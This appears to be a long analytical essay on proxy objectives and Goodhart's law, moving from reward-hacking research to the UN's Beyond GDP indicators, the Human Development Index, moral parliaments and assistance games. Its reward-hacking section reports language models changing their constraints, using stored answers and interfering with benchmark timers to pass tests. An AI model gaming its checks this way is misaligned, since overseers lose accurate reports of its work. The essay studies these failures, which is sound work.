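Some proxies might be safe however hard people optimise them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if a change of policy that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. For example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

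If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot has to choose a definite set of rooms. The proxy sometimes scores two choices equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.6, and otherwise doing nothing, scores 0.6 on average and is worth 0.6. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a robot free to use any probabilities will always have some pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, with two exceptions: the proxy ranks every policy as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. Considering only policies that come close to the highest score doesn't remove the problem.

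Any finite list of policies has at least one unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still ranks some policies above others. A society choosing between three fixed budgets might therefore have a safe proxy, if it could identify one. But governments rarely face such a short list, because they can usually spend a little more or less on anything. If a government could choose between policies by lottery, with any odds, life expectancy would be unhackable only if it ranked every such lottery exactly as the true goal did.

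Calling a proxy "hackable", however, means only that it ranks at least one pair of policies wrongly, and the optimiser may never encounter that pair. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its reward leaves out climate change. They also cite experiments in which Alexander Pan and colleagues deliberately gave AI systems flawed rewards in nine settings and found hacking in five.

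*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under people's existing policy, and call one hackable if maximising it leaves people worse off than that policy did. Maximising health takes the government from 13.4 to 10, so health is hackable in this sense. If the government had started with 100 units of knowledge and no health, maximising health would have left it exactly as well off as before. Whether a target does damage therefore depends partly on where a society starts.

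### The curve of true against measured reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised GPT-3 models to score highly on the smaller reward models.

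They used two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. With both methods, the measured reward kept rising while the true reward rose and then fell. If *d* is how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, the true reward was close to

*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

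*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation does harm. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the first formula, the true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

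Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues think the decline is mainly extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so when extra words no longer help.

The experiment probably understates the problem in two respects. It used another model's scores as the "truth", so it couldn't detect any gap between what raters approve and what people want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately.

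*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove it and may have made it worse. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

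### AI systems that exploit their tests

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often language models exploit flaws in their tasks when they can use software tools. The rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9 per cent. Some models, including OpenAI's o1, tried to change their constraints, especially on harder tasks. The two Claude models completed 86 and 88 per cent of the tasks, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o, so a model can do well without exploiting flaws.

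DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, and V3's rate was only 0.6 per cent. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the comparison as suggestive evidence that such training encourages a model to look for loopholes. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and all the models named here date from 2024 or 2025.

The survey also describes cases reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which models used stored answers or made their code look faster by interfering with the timer that measured it. The survey warns against combining such findings into a single rate, because studies differ in what they count as an exploit and how much opportunity they give a model to find one.

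Reward models are still easy to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open-source reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the model's weaknesses. Depending on the model, the good answer received the higher score 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For one model, the figure was only 21.4 per cent in the "hedge stripping" category, which presumably means removing expressions of uncertainty.

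A language model optimised against such a reward would learn to sound more certain than it should, as Vera would if she tried to maximise Goldman's measure of true belief. Using a larger reward model did not alone solve the problem, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most categories. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models were more robust, but they compared models of a single type.

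### Limiting the optimisation

A proxy can do a lot of good when the thing it measures is scarce. If a person has 20 units of health and 80 of knowledge, a little more health is worth twice as much to them as the same amount of knowledge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the benefit of a little more of it divided by the resources it takes. They prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, and the optimiser doesn't waste resources, then small enough increases in the proxy always make the person better off. A poor country where many infants die therefore has good reason to raise life expectancy, even though that measure leaves out other things that matter.

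The guarantee holds only near the starting point, so someone has to keep revising the proxy. If the government reviewed its policy after every ten units, it could stop at the even split. But the reviewers would have to know how much a little more knowledge was worth, and the government doesn't measure knowledge. They would need only a reliable judgement that health no longer deserved priority, not an exact figure. The world must also change slowly enough for them to notice in time.

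Even this fails if the optimiser might waste resources, because it could destroy a great deal of knowledge for a tiny gain in health. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch the optimiser off immediately.

Another remedy is to protect the omitted goods. Suppose the government keeps knowledge at 80 and spends only new resources on health. After 30 new units, it has 50 of health and 80 of knowledge, worth about 16.0, and every gain in the measure was also a real gain. For a whole society, it is hard to know which goods to protect, since they are the ones that nobody put in the objective.

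Gao and colleagues' formula also gives some support for frequent revision. If developers divide training into *k* stages and collect fresh ratings before each one, the final reward should rise by β*d* log *k*. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, an assumption that can't hold for an unlimited number of stages. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect on true reward as stopping early.

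Skalse and colleagues also mention quantilizers, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the options that people might ordinarily choose and picks one at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth, instead of always taking the top one. No option becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level. That limit is reassuring if ordinary choices are nearly harmless, but less so if one in a thousand is catastrophic, because the chance of catastrophe could rise to one in a hundred.

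Governments often limit optimisation by setting a threshold. This removes the reason to push a measure to its extreme, but it can still distort where effort goes. When British schools had to show how many pupils got at least a C in national exams, they concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D, because helping those who had no hope of a C or were certain of an A would not improve the figures.

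Independent checks also help. An outside evaluator exposed the contractors in Texarkana, and a teachers' union acted as a watchdog in a later experiment in Seattle. Goodhart apparently explained why an authority may not do this checking itself. Officials who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may ignore signs that people are manipulating the figures.

### Whether more measures help

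Using more measures reduces some of these problems. If the ministry averaged four exams with independent errors, the variance due to luck would fall to a quarter. A school scoring 20 points above average would then probably be 16 points better instead of 10. Cheating is also harder when it has to succeed on several exams, unless one trick works on all of them.

Omitted goods are harder to deal with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the website maximises the sum of only the attributes it measures, and the rest fall to 0, the final totals are:

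| Attributes measured | Final level of each | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |

In this example, each added measure improves the final result rather than only delaying the damage, but no attribute falls below 0. When an omitted attribute can fall without limit, as in the main theorem, leaving out one attribute of a hundred can be as disastrous as leaving out fifty.

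Soviet planners had the same difficulty with factories. The value, weight and number of goods had been useful summaries of output before they became official goals. Factories judged by value made a single product to avoid stopping to retool. A nail factory judged by weight made large nails, and one judged by number made small ones. Targets for weight and number together would have prevented both tricks, but the factory could still have made nails that bent. Donald Campbell expected several imperfect indicators to ease the problem, though he noted that another researcher, Ridgeway, doubted it. Manheim and Garrabrant think that multiple metrics behave similarly to single ones.

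A loss function for humanity that included truth as well as well-being would remove one reason to sacrifice knowledge for health. It could still leave out other goods, such as liberty, and the proxies for truth and well-being would have omissions of their own. For example, a measure of accurate belief based on a thousand questions would give schools a reason to teach those answers. People could add questions and goods whenever they noticed something missing, but the theorem assumes a fixed proxy, so it does not cover a goal that is revised in this way.

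## Ways to pursue several goals without a single number

A society can pursue well-being and truth without adding them together. The simplest way is to use a dashboard, a set of indicators that people read side by side. If health improves while knowledge declines, a dashboard shows both changes, whereas a total might show only a small gain. Somebody then has to decide whether the improvement in health was worth the decline in knowledge.

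### The UN's 31 indicators

The Secretary-General of the UN appointed fourteen experts in May 2025, after the Pact for the Future had called for measures to use alongside GDP. They published an interim report in November, invited comments online, and held a second retreat in Geneva in January. According to the United Nations, an event in October 2025 had stressed the need for a set of 15 to 20 indicators. The final report by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, published on 7 May 2026, has 31, in four components:

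| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles (peace, human rights, the planet) | 5 | Deaths in conflicts, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, household income |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, women's hourly earnings relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Environmental assets, trust in other people |

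None of the 31 indicators measures whether people's beliefs are true. The closest are the share of children who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics, and the share of young people and adults with computing skills. Like the schooling in the 2030 Agenda's targets, these skills only contribute to accurate belief. Another indicator is the share of people who have confidence in the civil service. A government could raise that share by hiding the civil service's mistakes.

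The report counts research and innovation among the "enablers" of well-being, but it leaves enablers off the dashboard, which covers only outcomes. The report therefore treats knowledge as a means to well-being, as Bentham did. Politics may also have played a part, since many of the people the expert group consulted warned against politically sensitive or methodologically contested indicators, and a test of whether citizens hold true beliefs would probably be both. A lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because the dashboard includes satisfaction with public services, for which only 18 per cent of countries have figures.

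### Why the experts proposed no headline figure

The experts wanted a headline figure to accompany the dashboard. They wrote that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse, and that GDP owes much of its influence to being a single number. But after long discussion they could not agree on which figure to propose. Their report explains that no method of combining indicators has universal support, and that different assumptions can lead to very different results. Even combining income with inequality requires a judgement about how much inequality matters.

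They described two candidates. The first takes household disposable income per person and raises it if the country is more equal than the global median in a base year, or lowers it if the country is less equal. The report doesn't specify an exact formula, but one possibility is to multiply income by (1 − *G*)/(1 − *R*), where *G* is the country's Gini index (0 for perfect equality, 1 if one person has everything) and *R* is the global median Gini index in the base year.

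Suppose *R* is 0.36. A country with an income of $20,000 and a Gini index of 0.44 has an adjusted income of $17,500. A country with an income of $18,000 and a Gini index of 0.28 has an adjusted income of $20,250, so the poorer country ranks higher.

The second candidate takes the figure from the first and lowers it for each additional dimension, such as health or environmental quality, in which the country falls short of a benchmark. Lowering the more equal country's figure by 10 per cent for short lives gives $18,225, which keeps it ahead, but lowering it by 20 per cent gives $16,200, which puts it behind. Researchers have estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life, but the experts said nobody had yet derived the weights for some other dimensions.

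Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe a similar method called equivalent income. It combines life expectancy, lifespan inequality and income inequality into one figure, which they have used to compare the European Union with the United States. Enrico Giovannini was also one of the fourteen experts.

The report compares several ways of setting weights:

- **Statistical methods** derive the weights from patterns in the data. Principal components analysis, for example, gives most weight to indicators that rise and fall together. If income, health and schooling moved together and accurate belief moved independently, accurate belief would get little weight however much it mattered.
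- **Equal weights** are easy to explain, but the experts call them "essentially arbitrary".
- **Deliberation** among experts, policymakers or the public makes the value judgements explicit, though the result depends on who takes part and how the organisers put the question.
- **People's preferences** can supply weights, either through their choices or through surveys that show how strongly each good predicts life satisfaction. Truth would then count only as far as it made people satisfied, which assumes the instrumental view. These surveys are also a poor guide to the relative size of effects.

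The experts based their second candidate on preferences. They recommended that the UN consider setting up a scientific committee to develop headline figures further.

Other researchers had pressed the group to go further. The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* said the group should not avoid an overall index just because the methods are contested. It also criticised simple weighted averages, because health and education often bring diminishing benefits and a shortage of one good can limit the value of another. United Nations University calls headline indices critically important because broad, fragmented sets of indicators often fail to steer decisions. Bizikova and Adhikari found that the most common recommendation in the literature they reviewed was to develop a headline figure.

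Governments disagree too. Guyana and Spain opened talks among the UN's members on the day the report came out. Spain asked for written contributions in July, and more than 160 arrived. According to a summary paper of 4 September, some want no headline indicators, some want a few and some want a single index. The United Nations says the talks resumed on 10 November 2026 under Spain and Malaysia and are to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

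Some governments have acted without waiting for a decision. IISD (2026), a research institute reporting on a UN event in July, said Mexico had linked its existing data to 21 of the 31 indicators and that the United Kingdom reports on 59 indicators of its own. An economist from the UN Development Programme suggested at the event that a single index could come later.

### The Human Development Index

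The UN already publishes such an index. The Human Development Index, or HDI, first appeared in 1990. Its founder, the economist Mahbub ul Haq, wanted one number as crude as national income but less blind to how people live. The HDI gives each country scores for health (*H*), education (*E*) and income (*I*), and since 2010 it has combined them with a geometric mean:

HDI = (*H* × *E* × *I*)^(1/3).

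The health score is (life expectancy − 20)/65, so it runs from 0 at 20 years to 1 at 85. The income score follows the logarithm of income per person, from 0 at $100 to 1 at $75,000. The education score combines the years of schooling that adults have had with the years that children can expect.

The three scores have equal weights, but this doesn't mean that a year of life is worth the same everywhere. With these formulas, the extra income that makes up for losing a year of life expectancy is roughly

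*Y* × ln(*Y*/100) / (life expectancy − 20),

where *Y* is income per person. For a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, it is about $58. For one with $60,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it is about $6,400, or 111 times as much.

The economist Martin Ravallion made this criticism in 2010, when the index had just changed to a geometric mean. He calculated that it valued an extra year of life at 51 cents of annual income per person in Zimbabwe and about $8,800 in Qatar. A poor country's HDI could therefore rise with only a little economic growth, even if its health service collapsed. The change had also lowered the value the index gave to a year of life in poor countries. With an ordinary average of the same three scores, the year of life in the first country is worth about $102 instead of $58.

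Jeni Klugman and colleagues, who had produced the 2010 index, replied that it measures people's capabilities, with income standing in for some of them, so it shouldn't be read as a price for life. That is a fair answer to the charge that the UN values a year of a Zimbabwean's life at 51 cents. But the index can still go up when people die younger, if their incomes rise enough.

The figures also depend on which life expectancy is scored as zero. If the health score started at 0 years instead of 20, the year in the poorer country would be worth about $38. The product of well-being and truth had the same problem.

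### Rights as limits

Some harms may be unsuitable for any index. The UN experts wrote that torture, extrajudicial killing and forced disappearance "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", and that their indicators need to be accompanied by legal commitments and institutional safeguards. Under this approach, rights rule out some options before anyone compares the rest.

Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints and distinguished them from goals. Suppose an official could stop five people from being tortured by torturing one. The official should do it if the goal is to have as few people tortured as possible, but must refuse if the ban on torture is a side constraint, even though more people will be tortured as a result. Many people find that refusal hard to accept when the number of victims is large enough. Some philosophers would lift the constraint to prevent a catastrophe,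 but they then have to say how many victims make a catastrophe.

A constraint can protect truth without assigning it a weight relative to well-being. A society might let its government pursue well-being by any means except deceiving the public. In the earlier example of a vaccine that harms one recipient in a million, this rule would forbid the ministry to deny the figure, however many lives the denial might save. The rule would not address ignorance that nobody had caused on purpose.

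When two rights conflict, many courts use a proportionality test. They ask whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it would serve that aim, whether a milder measure would do as well, and finally whether the benefit justifies the harm to the right. Only the last question requires judges to weigh one good against another, which takes at least a rough exchange rate between them. If the health ministry could prevent panic by publishing the vaccine's risk beside the much larger risk of the disease, secrecy would fail at the third question, and judges would not need to weigh truth against health.

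Risk is also a problem for absolute bans. Any criminal court will sometimes punish an innocent person, so a ban on any risk of doing so would close the criminal courts. To keep them open, someone has to decide how small the risk must be, weighing wrongful convictions against crimes that go unpunished.

### Thresholds and satisficing

Another approach is to make sure there is enough of each good. The economist Kate Raworth pictures this as a doughnut. The inner ring is a social foundation, below which people lack essentials such as food, health care or education. The outer ring is an ecological ceiling, beyond which human activity damages the systems that support life. The aim is to get everyone between the rings, and the picture doesn't rank countries that are already there.

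Andrew Fanning and Raworth updated the doughnut in 2025 with 35 indicators covering 2000 to 2022. Over that period, global GDP more than doubled and deprivation fell modestly, while ecological overshoot grew. They calculated that deprivation would have to fall five times faster to meet everyone's needs by 2030. The richest fifth of countries, with 15 per cent of the world's people, accounted for more than 40 per cent of the overshoot.

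Thresholds make some choices easy. If a country has enough roads and too little clean water, it should spend on water. But the doughnut doesn't determine whether to choose coal or solar power if people lack electricity and emissions are already above the ceiling. Counting people who fall short of several thresholds also requires weights. The multidimensional poverty index, one of the UN experts' 31 indicators, has ten components with set weights, and counts people as poor if their deprivations add up to at least a third of the total weight.

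For truth, a threshold might be that nine adults in ten know the facts they need to protect their health and to vote. This is easier to defend than a score for everything people believe, though someone would still have to choose the facts. A society that reached the threshold would have no further reason to fund research unless it had a separate goal for research.

Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how people make decisions with limited time and information, called a related method satisficing. The decision-maker sets an acceptable level for each goal, considers options one at a time, and takes the first that meets every level. Suppose a council wants at least 5 for well-being and 5 for truth, and the options, in the order it would consider them, score (6, 3), (5, 6) and (9, 9) on those two goals. It rejects the first and accepts the second without considering the third.

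When goals conflict, the outcome therefore depends partly on the order in which the council considers its options. If no option is good enough, the council has to choose which of its minimum levels to lower. Satisficing makes sense when searching further is expensive, but it is hard to defend if the council already knows about the (9, 9) option and could have it for the same price.

### Bargains and moral parliaments

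The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed a moral parliament for people who are unsure which moral view is right. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be correct, and the delegates debate, trade votes and decide. A society could do the same with its members' views, giving each view seats in proportion to its support.

Suppose 60 delegates care mainly about well-being and 40 mainly about truth, and the two sides disagree about both a health programme and opening the state archives. For the well-being delegates, getting their way is worth 10 on the health programme and 1 on the archives. For the truth delegates, it is worth 1 on the health programme and 10 on the archives. If the parliament decides by majority rule, the well-being delegates win both votes and get a total of 11, while the truth delegates get nothing.

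To avoid this, Toby Newberry and Ord, in a later version of the idea, decide each vote by a lottery in which an option's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the votes. Without a deal, the well-being delegates would expect 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 and the truth delegates 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. If each side gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 10. They will therefore make a deal to approve the health programme and open the archives, without having to agree on how much truth is worth.

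The conflict is harder to resolve when both sides care most about the same decision. If the only question were whether to publish a virus's genetic sequence, the delegates would have nothing to trade, and the result would depend on the lottery and how many seats each side has. The number of seats is also a kind of weight, although it measures support for a view and not the relative value of different goods. Delegates can also make bad bargains if they are mistaken about the consequences, as Rosa and Sam were about the wheat deal.

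### Objectives that a machine learns from people

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks designers should stop giving AI systems fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain about what those are, and learn about them from what people do. Researchers call the mathematical version an assistance game. In this game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the robot has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

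Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −15. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the person always knows whether the plan is good, they will approve a good plan and stop a bad one, so asking first is the robot's best option, with an expected value of 7.

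This depends on the person being a good judge. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case, asking is worth

7(1 − *e*) − 4.5*e* = 7 − 11.5*e*,

which falls below 2.5 when *e* is above about 0.39. The robot also loses its reason to ask if it becomes certain about the plan, even if its certainty is mistaken.

When one person's goals conflict, the robot tries to learn how that person would trade them off, and can ask when it isn't sure. It must allow for the person's mistakes, since people often do things that don't serve their goals. Russell's example is the Go champion Lee Sedol, whose losing moves against the program AlphaGo didn't show that he wanted to lose.

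Assistance games differ from Eckersley's proposal to leave some outcomes unranked, because they usually assume that the person has a complete reward function for the robot to discover. If the person has no settled rate for trading well-being against truth, the robot can't find one by observing more. Assistance games also leave conflicts between people unsolved. For these, Russell looks to Harsanyi's theorem and to adding up everyone's preferences with equal weight, which requires the same comparisons between people as any other sum.

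In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues propose letting users shape the aims of the AI systems they use. When a user's goals conflict, that user decides between them. One person with a serious illness could ask for every statistic, and another could ask to hear only what to do next. This works well for choices that mainly affect the user, but it can't settle whether a town should replace its lead pipes, because all the residents drink the same water. Users might also ask for flattery that harms people who never chose the system's aims.

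### Whether every choice reveals a weight

An economist might say that none of these methods avoids weights. Governments have fixed budgets, so when they pay for one thing they give up another, and their choices reveal how they value the two. Unstated weights still determine who lives and who learns to read, but nobody can check them.

Unstated weights can also be wasteful. Suppose a government has $10 million to spend each year:

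| Year | Health option | Literacy option | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save 5 lives | Teach 2,000 people to read | Health |
| 2 | Save 8 lives | Teach 1,500 people to read | Literacy |

Over the two years, the government saves 5 lives and teaches 1,500 people to read. The opposite choices would have saved 8 lives and taught 2,000 people. The government's first choice implies that a life is worth at least 400 new readers, but its second implies that a life is worth at most about 188. It would have avoided this inconsistency by writing down any single figure and using it for both choices.

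Real governments waste money in this way. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 measures for saving lives in the United States and estimated that moving the same money to the most cost-effective ones would save about 60,000 more lives a year. Their comparison shows how much harm people can do by never comparing their decisions, but it involved only one kind of good, so it doesn't show that health and knowledge share a scale.

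The first reply is that a choice reveals a weight only if the chooser thinks one option is better. Someone who regards two goods as incommensurable may still have to pick one, and the choice then shows only that they didn't think the one they picked was worse. If the government thinks a life is worth somewhere between 100 and 500 new readers, either option is acceptable in each year. Its mistake was to treat the second decision as if the first had never happened. Having chosen health in the first year, it could have chosen health again and saved 13 lives in all, and no other pair of choices would have saved more lives and also produced more new readers.

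The economist is partly right. A government that respected all its past decisions would gradually narrow its range of weights, and might eventually act as if it had a fixed one. It could still openly reverse an earlier decision, for example after learning that the children of literate parents are less likely to die.

The weights that a choice seems to reveal do not always predict the next choice. Suppose a society's level of truth, *T*, can range from 0 to 10, and the most well-being it can have is 10 − *T*²/10. The society requires a *T* of at least 4 and otherwise maximises well-being, so it chooses a *T* of 4 and a well-being of 8.4. A society that maximised well-being plus 0.8*T* would make the same choice, so an observer might conclude that the first society gives truth a weight of 0.8.

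Then technology improves, and the most well-being the society can have becomes 20 − *T*²/20. A society that gave truth a weight of 0.8 would now raise *T* to 8. A society with a threshold stays at 4, so the observer would have to conclude that its weight on truth had fallen to 0.4, although its rule hasn't changed. The threshold explains both choices better than a more complicated function that an economist could still fit to them, and citizens who want to object would do better to argue about the threshold.

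The second reply is that people should keep arguing about trade-offs rather than settle them in advance. Amartya Sen has long held that the weights on different parts of well-being should come from public discussion. Circumstances change, and citizens may learn what they value only when they face a particular decision. The economist can answer that discussion goes better when the weights are stated openly, and the expert group likewise thought a headline figure had the advantage of making priorities more explicit.

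Publishing a formula does little to expose its trade-offs. The HDI's equal weights were public, but few readers would have guessed the value they implied for a year of life in Zimbabwe before Ravallion calculated it. A government could instead publish the consequences of each large decision, such as 5 lives against 2,000 more people learning to read, and compare them with those of its earlier decisions. It could also report when one option ranks first under every weighting its citizens find reasonable, and hold a vote when none does.

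People can correct a trade-off through public argument only if they can see it. If a government raised life satisfaction by misleading its citizens, the UN's dashboard would show an improvement in one indicator and no loss in any other.
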